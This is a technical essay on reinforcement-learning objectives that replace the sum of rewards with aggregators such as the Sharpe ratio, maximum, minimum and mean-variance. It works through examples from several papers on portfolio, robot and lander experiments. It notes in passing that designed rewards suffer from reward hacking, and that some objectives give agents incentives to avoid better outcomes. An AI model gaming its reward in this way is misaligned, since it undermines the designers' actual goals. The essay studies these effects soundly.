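The maximum and the minimum each depend on a single step, but an investor cares about every step and about how much the steps differ. Returns of 1% and 1% have the same mean as returns of 20% and −18%, but the second pair is much less predictable and loses money overall. The Sharpe ratio rewards a high mean and penalises variability:

$$\text{Sharpe}(r_1,\dots,r_n) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

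where $m$ is the mean of the rewards and $v$ is their variance over time steps. In finance, one usually subtracts the return of a safe investment first. Tang and colleagues use plain returns, the change in a portfolio's value divided by its previous value.

### The recursion and an early reward of 4

A program can compute the Sharpe ratio by keeping the number of rewards, their mean and their variance, $(n, m, v)$, and updating them with Welford's method. Post-processing then divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$. The table applies this to two continuations, $[1, 1.1]$ and $[3, 5]$, and then adds a reward of 4 to the front of each.

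| Rewards included | Steady: $(n, m, v)$ | Ratio | Uneven: $(n, m, v)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last one | (1, 1.1, 0) | undefined | (1, 5, 0) | undefined |
| last two | (2, 1.05, 0.0025) | **21** | (2, 4, 1) | 4 |
| with the earlier 4 | (3, 2.03, 1.94) | 1.46 | (3, 4, 0.67) | **4.90** |

On their own, the rewards 1 and 1.1 have a far higher Sharpe ratio than 3 and 5. After an earlier reward of 4, they have a far lower one, because 4 is far from both 1 and 1.1 but equals the mean of 3 and 5. The rewards 1 and 1.1 keep the higher ratio only if the earlier reward is between about −0.08 and 2.1. With the mean, an earlier reward can reverse the preference only between continuations of different lengths, but with the Sharpe ratio it can also do so between continuations of the same length.

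The first row of the table shows another problem. A constant stream of rewards has a standard deviation of 0, so its ratio is undefined, and a single reward is always a constant stream. A planner that works backward therefore cannot rank its options for the last step. One remedy is to add a small number to the standard deviation, but this number affects the ranking. With 0.01 added, a constant stream of 3 scores 300, while the rewards 3 and 3.1 score 51. With 0.1 added, they score 30 and 20.

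### When a higher reward lowers the score

The Sharpe ratio can fall even when the agent receives more reward at one step and no less at any other. If the second reward in the sequence 1, 1.1 rises to 5, the mean almost triples, but the standard deviation grows by a factor of 40, so the ratio falls from 21 to 1.5.

We can work out where this starts. Hold all rewards but one fixed, and let $S$ be the sum of the fixed rewards and $Q$ the sum of their squares, with $S$ positive. As the remaining reward increases, the ratio rises until that reward reaches

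$$\frac{Q}{S} = m + \frac{v}{m},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the fixed rewards. Beyond this point, the ratio falls.

For a stock portfolio, the limit is too high to matter much. If daily returns have a mean of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 0.8%, the best possible return for one more day is about 12.9%, and few diversified portfolios ever gain that much in a day. The limit is much tighter when rewards vary little compared with their mean. Nägele and colleagues suggest using the ratio to manage chronic disease, where stable health is preferable to sporadic improvement. If a patient's daily health score has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the best value for one more day is 10.1. A day at 12 would give a lower ratio than a day at 10.1, so an agent trained on this objective would have an incentive to avoid the healthier day.

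When the mean is negative, more variability raises the Sharpe ratio. The rewards −1 and −1.1 have a ratio of −21, and −1 and −5 have a ratio of −1.5, so an agent that can't avoid losses can raise its ratio by making one of them larger. Even when all rewards are positive, subtracting the same amount from each can reverse a ranking. Subtracting 0.9 from every reward in the table's two continuations changes their ratios from 21 and 4 to 3 and 3.1.

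A better algorithm can handle preference reversals, but it can't stop a higher reward from lowering the score, because the Sharpe ratio itself can fall when a reward rises. An algorithm that maximises the ratio perfectly will choose a lower reward when a higher one would reduce the ratio.

### Three ways to train for the ratio

The oldest of the three methods that Tang and colleagues compare is the *differential Sharpe ratio*, from work by Moody and Saffell (2001) and an earlier paper with co-authors. The program keeps a moving average $A$ of the returns and a moving average $B$ of their squares, both of which give more weight to recent returns. After each return $R$, it pays the agent

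$$D = \frac{B\,(R-A) - \tfrac12 A\,(R^2-B)}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}},$$

which is approximately proportional to the change that this return makes to the moving ratio. Suppose $A = 1$ and $B = 1.25$. A return of 1 then earns a payment of 1, a return of 1.25 earns 1.25, and a return of 2 earns −1. The payment peaks at $R = B/A$, which corresponds to the limit $Q/S$ above.

These are ordinary rewards, so any standard algorithm can maximise their sum. But the formula is a first-order approximation, and the moving averages give old returns less and less weight. The sum therefore doesn't equal the Sharpe ratio of the whole period, and a policy that maximises the sum may not maximise the ratio.

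The second method, the conversion by Nägele and colleagues, removes this discrepancy by making each new reward equal to the change in the running ratio. The state includes the running mean of the original rewards, the running mean of their squares and their number. For the original rewards 1, 1.1 and 5, the running ratio is first undefined, then 21, then 1.27. If the program treats the undefined ratio as 0, the new rewards are 0, 21 and −19.73, which add up to 1.27. Because the agent knows the summary of its past rewards, preference reversals do no harm. A practical drawback is that two similar original rewards at the start can produce a huge new reward, followed by a large negative one when a different original reward arrives.

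Direct recursion, the method of Tang and colleagues, leaves the rewards and the state unchanged, so it needs neither the approximation nor the extra state variables. A neural network estimates the count, mean and variance of the rewards still to come, and the agent judges each action by the resulting ratio. But this ratio covers only the remaining rewards, while the evaluation covers the whole episode. In a one-year episode, a decision with five days to go depends on the estimated ratio for those five days. Since the Sharpe ratio allows preference reversals, the action with the highest ratio for those days can differ from the one with the highest ratio for the year.

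### The portfolio test

Tang and colleagues compared the three methods on an investment task simulated with market data from 2006 to 2021. Every day, the agent divides its money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500. Its state contains recent returns of the indices and measures of their volatility. The agent trains on five years of data, is evaluated on the next year and tested on the year after that. The window then moves forward by a year, which gives ten test years, from 2012 to 2021. All three methods use PPO.

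Nägele and colleagues had already compared the first two methods in the same environment. The table shows the average Sharpe ratios from both papers.

| Method | Tang and colleagues, test years | Nägele and colleagues, training years | Nägele and colleagues, test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential ratio | 0.29 ± 1.22 | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 0.53 ± 0.26 |
| Conversion to ordinary rewards | 0.48 ± 0.79 | 13.33 ± 1.14 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |
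| Direct recursion | 1.12 ± 0.92 | – | – |

The standard deviations in the two papers are not comparable. Tang and colleagues report theirs across five random seeds, the numbers that determine a training run's random choices. Nägele and colleagues trained five groups of five agents and report theirs between groups.

Direct recursion has the highest average, but the spreads in the first column overlap heavily. An average of several runs is more precise than a single run, so this overlap doesn't rule out a real difference. With five independent runs per method, direct recursion's lead of 0.64 over the conversion has a standard error of about 0.54, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 1.9 for the true lead. Its lead over the differential ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.68. These results are compatible with a large advantage for direct recursion or none.

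A year-by-year comparison might be more informative, because all three methods are tested on the same market in a given year. Tang and colleagues report that direct recursion was the best or "highly competitive" in eight of the ten test years, which is encouraging, though those eight include years in which another method did better.

They attribute the result to the match between the training objective and the evaluation. That could explain a lead over the differential ratio, but it explains less convincingly a lead over the conversion, whose rewards add up to the exact ratio. Discounting may be the reason for the second lead. Tang and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.9 among their PPO settings. If the conversion ran with the same factor, a reward 22 days ahead counted for about a tenth of its value, and the discounted rewards would no longer add up to the Sharpe ratio.

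The older experiment suggests that the choice of objective may not be the main difficulty. Training on the exact ratio clearly beat training on the differential ratio in the training years, by 13.33 to 10.51, but the advantage disappeared in the evaluation and test years. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the agents learned peculiarities of the training years that did not recur. The ratio fell from above 10 to about 0.5 on new data, so optimising it more exactly on the old data can't help much. They expect the exact objective to do better if realistic market simulators can supply more varied training data.

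### A loss that compares only ratios

The PPO variant for direct recursion has a weakness in its training loss, the quantity that the value network learns to minimise. According to the published pseudocode, the loss is

$$L = \sum_t \Big(\text{post}(\tau_\phi(s_t)) - \text{post}(\hat\tau_t)\Big)^2.$$

Here $\tau_\phi(s_t)$ is the network's estimate of the count, mean and variance, and $\hat\tau_t$ is the statistic of the rewards that the agent received from time $t$ onward. The program applies post-processing to both before comparing them, so the loss depends only on the ratio, which is the same for many different statistics. The count doesn't appear in the ratio, so the loss doesn't train the network to estimate it correctly.

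This does no harm as long as the program uses only the ratio. But to judge an action, it often takes one or more observed rewards and combines them with the network's statistic for a later state. This is bootstrapping, and it requires the whole statistic. Suppose the remaining ten rewards have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and the next reward is 1:

| Network's estimate $(n, m, v)$ | Ratio | Ratio after adding a reward of 1 |
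|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0.25), correct | 2 | 2.10 |
| (10, 4, 4) | 2 | 1.78 |
| (2, 1, 0.25) | 2 | 2.45 |

All three estimates have the same loss. With the correct estimate, the reward improves the ratio slightly. With the second, the same reward appears to make the ratio worse, and with the third, the improvement appears more than four times too large. Training could therefore discourage a good action even though the network predicts every ratio perfectly.

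Estimates from complete episodes avoid the error because they compare an observed ratio with a predicted one and never use the network's count, mean or variance separately. The portfolio experiment relied mostly on shorter estimates. It used generalised advantage estimation with a blending parameter of 0.9, which gives about 65% of the weight to estimates with at most ten observed rewards when many steps remain.

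An obvious remedy is to compare the count, mean and variance separately in the loss. The program already has the observed values, and in an episode of fixed length it can calculate the count from the date. Tang and colleagues' version of Q-learning does something similar, because it updates the statistic directly. Their version of TD3 compares only post-processed values and computes every target from the network's own statistic for the next state, so an error in the statistic can spread to the values. They don't report testing the separate comparison, so it is unclear how much the problem affected their results.

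### Why variance across outcomes is hard to optimise

Much of the older literature instead uses the variance of the *total* reward across random outcomes. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that it is NP-hard to find a policy whose total reward has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. An algorithm that solved every case of this problem quickly would also give a fast way to solve thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found one.

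Their proof takes the problem of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums and turns it into a decision process. A coin toss first decides whether the episode ends at once with a total of 0 or continues through one state for each number, where the agent either adds the number to its total or subtracts it. The variance of the total is 0 only if the second branch also ends at 0, which is possible only if the numbers can be split equally. For example, the agent can reach 0 with 3, 5 and 8 by adding 3 and 5 and subtracting 8, but no choice of signs works for 3, 5 and 9.

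When the numbers are small, a program can solve the puzzle by tracking the possible totals. For 30 numbers of at most 100 each, there are about a billion combinations of signs, but the total always lies between −3,000 and 3,000, so the program has to store at most 6,001 values at each step. With very large numbers, the list of possible totals can become enormous. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give exact and approximate algorithms of this kind, whose running time depends on the size of the numbers.

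These algorithms need policies that can take past rewards into account. Suppose the first reward is 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it knows the first reward, it can always make the total 1, so the variance is 0. If its choice depends only on the state and the time, the total still varies with the first reward.

For policies without this memory, the problem is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. The proof encodes a logical formula as a decision process with rewards of only 1, 0 and −1. The formula is made up of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds, such as "$x$ is true" or "$y$ is false". The process picks a clause at random, and the agent selects a condition from it. The agent receives 1 or −1, depending on whether the condition requires the variable to be true or false,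 and moves to a state for that variable. There it has to cancel the first reward to bring the total to 0. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the opposite one, but an agent without memory has to make the same choice in that state whichever clause it came from, so its policy amounts to a fixed assignment of true and false to the variables. It can keep the total at 0 only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

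Under a variance limit, randomised policies can also do better than deterministic ones, which never happens when the objective is the expected sum. Suppose one action always gives 0, another has a mean and a variance of 1, and the variance limit is 0.5. A deterministic agent has to take the first action and gets 0. An agent that takes the second action a quarter of the time has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.44.

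Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that under this objective, an agent that has been lucky early on may deliberately seek losses later, because a total far above the mean increases the variance as much as one equally far below it. Penalizing variance across time steps can likewise make an agent turn down a high reward.

*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the field as lacking an efficient mean-variance method for rewards accumulated over a fixed number of steps. It gives multi-period investment and inventory management as applications. Given the hardness result, any method for this problem probably has to exploit special structure, accept approximate answers or take a long time on some problems.

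### Solving a ratio as a series of sums

The Sharpe ratio over time steps is easier to optimise when the environment is deterministic and all episodes have the same length. The ratio then depends only on the sum $S$ of the rewards and the sum $Q$ of their squares, both of which add up one step at a time. Variance across outcomes requires the program to keep track of totals because it involves the square of the *total* reward, which is not a sum of separate terms for each step.

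In this case, the plan with the best Sharpe ratio also maximises an ordinary sum. Let $S^*$ and $Q^*$ be the best plan's two sums, with $S^*$ positive, and set $\kappa = S^*/(2Q^*)$. For plans of equal length with positive sums, a higher ratio means a higher value of $S^2/Q$, so every such plan satisfies $Q \ge S^2 Q^*/S^{*2}$. It follows that

$$S - \kappa Q \;\le\; S - \frac{S^2}{2S^*} \;\le\; \frac{S^*}{2} \;=\; S^* - \kappa Q^*.$$

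Plans with a sum of 0 or less also stay below this bound. The best plan therefore maximises the sum of $r - \kappa r^2$, a standard objective that preserves order.

In the opening example, the best plan after an earlier reward of 4 has $S^* = 12$ and $Q^* = 50$, so $\kappa = 0.12$. The rewards 3 and 5 then contribute 1.92 + 2 = 3.92, while 1 and 1.1 contribute only 1.83. Without the earlier reward, $\kappa$ is 0.475, and the steady rewards 1 and 1.1 are better because they contribute 1.05, compared with −8.15 for 3 and 5. So $\kappa$ summarizes the information about the rest of the episode that is needed to make the choice. $\kappa$ isn't known in advance, but the program can solve the ordinary problem for a fine grid of values, compute the true ratio of each resulting plan and keep the best.

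*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a related approach, in which $\kappa$ is now a guess at the optimal ratio itself. Its algorithm looks for the policy with the largest numerator minus $\kappa$ times the denominator, sets $\kappa$ to that policy's ratio, and repeats until $\kappa$ stops changing. For example, suppose the objective is the squared Sharpe ratio, and two policies have squared means of 4 and 9 and variances of 1 and 1.5. With $\kappa = 4$, the first scores 4 − 4 = 0 and the second scores 9 − 6 = 3, so the algorithm picks the second and sets $\kappa$ to 9/1.5 = 6. The scores are then −2 and 0, so the algorithm picks the second policy again and stops because $\kappa$ stays at 6.

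The variance needs an additional step because it depends on the policy's mean, which is unknown until the algorithm has found the policy. For each $\kappa$, the algorithm tries a series of fixed values $y$ in place of the mean. With $y$ fixed, the squared deviation $(r-y)^2$ is an ordinary cost at each step, so the algorithm can use policy iteration, a standard method that alternately evaluates a policy and improves it. After each attempt, the algorithm discards a range of values around $y$, stopping when none are left.

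### The long-run average reward

The same idea works for the mean, which is the sum of the rewards divided by their number. The student from the earlier example, who starts with a mark of 0, can reach a mean of 9/11, or about 0.82. If we subtract 9/11 from every mark and add up the results, the total is −0.64 with the single exam and 0 with the series of ten. The series is now the better choice at the decision point too, because the constant 9/11 reflects the whole record, including the bad mark.

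In continuing tasks, this leads to an established objective, the *long-run average reward*, which is the limit of the mean as the number of steps grows. Let $\rho$ be the best achievable average. If it doesn't depend on the starting state, the optimality equation is

$$\rho + h(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \Big],$$

where $h(s)$ measures how much better or worse it is to start in state $s$ than in some reference state. For the office robot, searching with a high battery and recharging with a low one gives an average of 1.87 per step, while always waiting gives 1. Taking the high battery as the reference, $h$ is 0 for high and −1.87 for low, and these values satisfy the equation.

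Preference reversals disappear because finitely many earlier rewards don't affect an infinite average. The update adds $r - \rho$ to the later value, so it preserves order. It also works with random outcomes because expectation is linear. However, it isn't a contraction. Adding the same constant to every $h(s)$ also gives another solution, so algorithms have to fix a reference value.

The objective also doesn't depend on anything temporary. A robot that wastes its first million steps and then works perfectly has the same long-run average as one that works perfectly from the start.

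## Changing the aggregator or changing the reward

Tang and colleagues propose that designers align an agent's behaviour with a goal by choosing the aggregator instead of changing the reward function. This makes most sense when the rewards are measurements, such as a portfolio's daily return or the rate of a network link. Two investors may disagree about how much risk to take but agree on the portfolio's daily returns, so it seems natural to keep the returns and change only the rule that combines them.

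Rewards are hard to get right when designers have to invent them. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, point out that even experts commonly design reward functions by trial and error, and the results still suffer from redundant terms, reward hacking and rankings of behaviour that people don't share. Choosing the numbers is part of the difficulty. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, repeat an example from earlier work in which someone has to choose a numerical penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

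In an appendix, Tang and colleagues describe changing the aggregator and changing the reward as complementary approaches. They consider the sum a good fit when progress accumulates steadily and the timing of rewards matters little. They also concede that no aggregator can make up for uninformative rewards, and that finding a suitable one may take expert knowledge or experiments.

### What the trained agents did

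Tang and colleagues' simplest experiment uses a 3-by-4 grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right one. Every step has a small negative reward that depends on the cell, and the goal gives a positive reward. They trained agents by Q-learning with the discounted sum, the discounted maximum, the discounted minimum and the mean. The results of each experiment agreed across three random seeds.

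With the maximum, the agent ignored the step penalties and favoured short paths. Only the goal gives a positive reward, so that reward alone determines the score, and the discount shrinks it with every step. The minimum made the agent risk-averse, since a single cell with a large penalty can determine the score. The mean favoured paths with a high average reward per step. Another objective was the maximum minus $\lambda$ times the range (the maximum minus the minimum), which equals $(1-\lambda)$ times the maximum plus $\lambda$ times the minimum.

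In a second environment, the agent moves through wind toward a fixed goal and receives higher rewards near the centre. When trained with PPO, it took paths with high peak rewards under the maximum, conservative paths under the minimum, and paths between these two under the mean with a penalty for variance.

The harder tests simulated a lunar lander, a one-legged robot called Hopper and a four-legged robot called Ant. Tang and colleagues trained them with TD3, using five aggregators and four random seeds.

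| Aggregator | Lunar lander | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | smooth descent, little fuel | good on most measures | stable, efficient walking |
| Discounted maximum | hard thrusts, erratic flight, risk of crashing | lunges and loses its balance | runs too fast and rolls over |
| Minimum | cautious descent | stops using its motors and falls | stays close to the ground and collapses |
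| Sum plus maximum | like the sum, slightly more aggressive | high peaks, occasional falls | fast and less stable |
| Sum minus variance | stays in the air | controlled, slightly lower rewards | steady, with longer episodes |

The experiments leave little doubt that the aggregator affects behaviour, because the differences are large, even though four runs are few. The experiments are weaker evidence that choosing an aggregator aligns behaviour with a goal. For example, someone who picks the minimum for a walking robot presumably wants it to walk carefully, but the robot falls over.

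### Rewards designed for a sum

The reward function explains the falls. At each step, Hopper receives a fixed bonus for being upright, plus a reward for moving forward, minus a penalty for using its motors. A fall ends the episode but has no penalty of its own.

When rewards are summed, the upright bonus keeps the robot on its foot because a fall cuts off all later bonuses. If the score is the minimum reward instead, further steps can lower the score but never raise it. A robot that receives a reward of 1 for 1,000 steps scores 1, and so does a robot that receives 1 for ten steps and then falls. Tang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the motor cost, which usually determines the lowest reward, so the agent avoids it by not using the motors. The lack of a penalty for falling makes this strategy even more attractive.

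The lander's rewards include a large penalty for crashing, so a crash sets the minimum reward. This probably explains why the same aggregator produced sensible behavior in the lander but not in the walking robots.

The maximum fails on Hopper for a similar reason. The reward rises with speed, so one fast lunge can determine the maximum, and a fall afterwards does not lower it.

The hovering lander shows that, with a variance penalty, the best policy can depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a flight has 49 rewards of 0 and then a reward of 100 for landing. Ignoring the discount, the sum is 100 and the variance is 196, so the sum minus the variance is −96. Hovering is better, since it earns 0 at every step and scores 0. If we divide all rewards by 100, the landing scores 1 − 0.0196 = 0.98, and landing is better. Under the sum alone, this rescaling would not change the best policy. Tang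 and colleagues likewise attribute the hovering to a conflict between the variance penalty and the large rewards at the end of a flight. The same penalty did little harm to the walking robots, whose rewards are similar from step to step when they move well.

Switching from the sum to another aggregator may therefore still require the designer to change the rewards, for example by adding a penalty for falling or using a different unit.

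An alternative is to use the new aggregator only for the part of the goal that needs it. Nägele and colleagues did this with a lunar lander in random wind, keeping the usual sum for landing and fuel but subtracting $c$ times the highest speed of the flight, because even brief excessive speed may overheat a spacecraft. For comparison, they trained agents with a penalty of $c$ times the squared speed at every step. They used PPO with five random seeds and varied $c$. The penalty on the highest speed consistently gave the better trade-off between the usual rewards and top speed. Some advantage was to be expected because only the agents with that penalty were trained on top speed itself, which is also the reason to include it in the objective.

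Shi and Knox reach a similar mixture through reward design. In their procedure, the designer lists aims, such as avoiding traffic and driving smoothly, and asks why each one matters until only fundamental aims remain. The designer then finds measurable outcomes for these aims, drops the redundant ones, and fits a weight to each of the rest by asking a person to choose between pairs of hypothetical trips. Each question roughly halves the set of remaining possible weights. The outcomes for a car trip include its duration and its peak acceleration. Duration is a sum over steps, but peak acceleration is a maximum, so their method already involves a choice of aggregator.

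### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis claims that an expected sum of rewards can express every goal. If it is true, no goal strictly needs another aggregator. Tang and colleagues take no position on the hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions under which it holds.

They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between random mixtures of histories. The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

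- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

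Preferences that meet these four conditions have a utility function $u$, which gives each history a number such that the preferred prospect always has the higher average utility. The change in utility after each step can then serve as the agent's reward, though it may depend on the whole history. Nägele and colleagues similarly use the change in the running score as a reward.

The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. Let $t \cdot A$ be the prospect $A$ with one extra step $t$ in front. In terms of utility, the condition is

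$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

The extra step may shrink the difference between two prospects, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that is the same for every pair. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a reward for each single step such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history $h$. This is the discounted sum again, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

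The maximum fails the fifth condition because no single $\gamma(t)$ works for every pair of continuations. Suppose a reward of 4 comes before two continuations whose largest rewards are 5 and 3. Their scores become 5 and 4, so the difference shrinks from 2 to 1, a factor of one half. If the largest rewards are instead 10 and 5, the same reward leaves both scores unchanged, and the factor is 1.

The *expected* maximum does meet the first four conditions, because it averages a number assigned to each history. The same is true of the expected aggregate for any other aggregator with finite scores. An ordinary sum can therefore express all these goals if the state contains enough information about past rewards.

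For expected aggregates, then, changing the aggregator can be more convenient than changing the reward, but it doesn't let the designer express more objectives. The designer can leave the state unchanged when using the maximum in a deterministic environment, but if outcomes are random or the aggregate is the mean, the agent may need the larger state in either approach.

The aggregate of expectations, by contrast, can violate independence. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally good prospects is as good as either one. In the earlier toss between the rewards 10, 0 and 0, 10, each sequence has a maximum of 10, but the expected reward at each step is 5, so the maximum of expectations is 5. No sum of rewards can reproduce this objective, even if the rewards depend on the whole history.

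### Which limits a new aggregator lifts

In practice the state is often fixed, and then a sum of rewards cannot express every task. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to describe a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that some tasks have no suitable reward function.

In one of their examples, the agent chooses between actions 1 and 2 in each of two states, and the task is to use a different action in each. Suppose it visits each state once. With a sum, a policy scores $x_i + y_j$, where $x_i$ comes from its action in the first state and $y_j$ from its action in the second. The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to $(x_1 + y_2) + (x_2 + y_1)$, which equals the total for the two unacceptable ones, $(x_1 + y_1) + (x_2 + y_2)$. The two acceptable policies can therefore both be optimal only if the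 unacceptable ones are optimal too.

The range solves this problem if the reward is 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2 in both states. Policies that use both actions then have a range of 1, and the others have a range of 0. We can solve another of their examples, always moving in the same direction across a grid, in a similar way by giving each of the four directions a different reward and *minimising* the range, which is 0 only if the agent never changes direction.

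Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state also resolves the first example, without using the range. If the agent remembers its previous action, an ordinary reward for switching is enough. Neither remedy works for some tasks, such as a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same rewards, so every aggregator gives them the same score.

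Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms for a designer who knows the environment and can list the acceptable policies. The algorithms find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. When they sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried, so inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived examples. A task can also be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward function that works in both, which is a problem for a designer who is unsure about the environment.

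Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a reward function can reproduce a whole ranking of policies. With a sum of rewards, any single deterministic policy that depends only on the state can be made optimal, for instance by giving 1 for each of its actions and 0 for all others. This is of little help to a designer who doesn't know the policy yet. Training in a complex environment also rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

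Changing the reward usually can't capture attitudes to risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. A sum of rewards over the same states provably can't reproduce the ranking given by a curved utility of the total. An aggregator that takes the square root of the sum in post-processing can, because the certain 5 then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. The best choice under a square root can still depend on how much the agent has already earned.

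Goals with several objectives are harder to capture by changing the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of them. Suppose a bus operator wants to maximise service to the worse-served of two districts, and three timetables give the districts totals of (10, 2), (2, 10) and (5, 5). The third is best by this standard. But for any district weights that add up to 1, one of the first two timetables has a weighted total of at least 6, while the third has 5.

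Taking the minimum over time steps doesn't help, because the operator has to compare the districts' totals, not their service at different moments. An aggregator could carry a total for each district and take the smaller at the end, but it would need two rewards at every step. A reward function that merges the districts into one number loses this information. The recursion also allows preference reversals. On its own, a continuation of (5, 5) has a larger minimum than (10, 2). But if the second district has already had service worth 8, the totals are (5, 13) and (10, 10), so (10, 2) is better.

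No expected aggregate can express a limit on *average* cost, however it scores individual histories. Suppose the average cost may not exceed 1. Plan A earns 5 at a cost of 1, and plan B earns 10 at a cost of 2, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose each plan is carried out only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise nothing is done. A then earns 2.5 on average, while B earns 5 at an average cost of 1. B is now within the limit and earns more, so it is better. This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example, and any ranking by an expected aggregate must satisfy independence.

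Skalse and Abate add a class of goals that they call *modal*, which concern what the agent could have done. An example is the goal that a robot should always be *able* to return to its starting point. If a robot walks the same route and receives the same rewards in two buildings, but in one of them a door has locked behind it, every aggregator gives both walks the same score. To distinguish them, the reward function itself would have to depend on whether the way back is open.

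### Shaping, shifts and rankings

Designers often add temporary rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to do this without changing the best policy, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. In the discounted sum, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. It depends on the starting state alone, so it changes the score of every policy by the same amount.

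The potential terms do not cancel when rewards are aggregated by their maximum. For example, one path may give rewards of 4 and then 0, and another 0 and then 5, without discounting. If the first path leads through a state with a potential of 10 and all other potentials are 0, the agent receives an extra 10 when it enters that state and loses 10 when it leaves.

| | First path | Second path | Better path |
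|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4, 0 | 0, 5 | |
| Sum | 4 | 5 | second |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 | second |
| Rewards with shaping | 14, −10 | 0, 5 | |
| Sum | 4 | 5 | second |
| Maximum | 14 | 5 | first |

Under the maximum, the agent keeps credit for the temporary 10 because the later −10 doesn't cancel it. The minimum has the opposite problem, because the −10 becomes the worst step of the path even though nothing is wrong with the path.

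State augmentation avoids this if the designer converts the objective first and adds the shaping afterwards. With the original rewards, the running maximum increases by 4 then 0 on the first path, and by 0 then 5 on the second. These increases are summed like ordinary rewards, so the potentials cancel as usual and the second path remains better.

Shi and Knox object to shaping more generally, arguing that it tends to encode how people think a task should be done instead of the outcome they want. A designer who agrees may not mind doing without shaping. With the maximum, a designer can also guide the agent through intermediate rewards that are smaller than the reward for the goal, as Veviurko and colleagues did in their mazes.

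In deterministic environments, replacing every reward by an increasing function of itself doesn't change which plan is best under the undiscounted maximum, because the largest reward is still the largest. If a designer changes rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 10 and 1,000, a plan that earned a single 3 still beats a plan that earned two 2s. Under the sum, the second plan is better before the change (4 versus 3), but the first is better after it (1,000 versus 20). A designer who uses the maximum therefore only has to rank the possible results, and doesn't need to decide how many scuffed walls are as bad as one dropped fork.

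The next table shows whether the best plan is certain to stay the best under each change. It covers complete plans from the same starting state in a deterministic environment, with all potentials 0 at the end of an episode.

| Change to every reward | Undiscounted sum | Mean | Undiscounted maximum or minimum | Discounted maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | yes | yes | yes | yes |
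| Add a constant | if all plans are equally long | yes | yes | no |
| Add potential differences | yes | if all plans are equally long | no | no |
| Apply an increasing function | no | no | yes | no |

### Zero point, scale, length and step

A designer who uses a discounted maximum or minimum has to decide what a reward of 0 means. In drug discovery, for example, a common measure of a compound's activity is minus the base-10 logarithm of the concentration needed for an effect. Changing the unit from moles per litre to nanomoles per litre subtracts 9 from every score. Suppose one search finds a compound that scores 7 on the first step and then stops, while another finds compounds that score 6, 6 and 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted maxima are 7 and 6.48, so the first search is better. In nanomoles per litre, the rewards are −2 for the first search and −3, −3 and −1 for the second. The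 discounted maxima are then −2 and −0.81, so the second search is better, although the compounds are the same. If the task has a time limit, dropping the discount solves this problem. Otherwise the rewards need a natural zero, such as no profit or no data transmitted.

An objective that combines quantities in different units depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards are in dollars, their sum is in dollars but their variance is in squared dollars, so the weight of a variance penalty depends on whether rewards are counted in dollars or cents. Using the standard deviation as the penalty avoids this problem because it has the same unit as the rewards. In the lander example, the standard deviation is 14, so landing scores 100 − 14 = 86 and beats hovering in any unit. The balance between the sum and the penalty still shifts with the length of the episode, since a sum keeps growing over time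 while a standard deviation need not.

The designer also has to consider whether the agent can end an episode. Suppose an agent has received a 5 and can either stop or continue and receive a 4. Continuing raises the sum from 5 to 9 and leaves the undiscounted maximum at 5, but lowers the mean to 4.5 and the minimum to 4. An agent trained on the mean or the minimum will therefore stop. If stopping means falling over or abandoning the job, the designer has to fix the episode's length or penalize ending it early.

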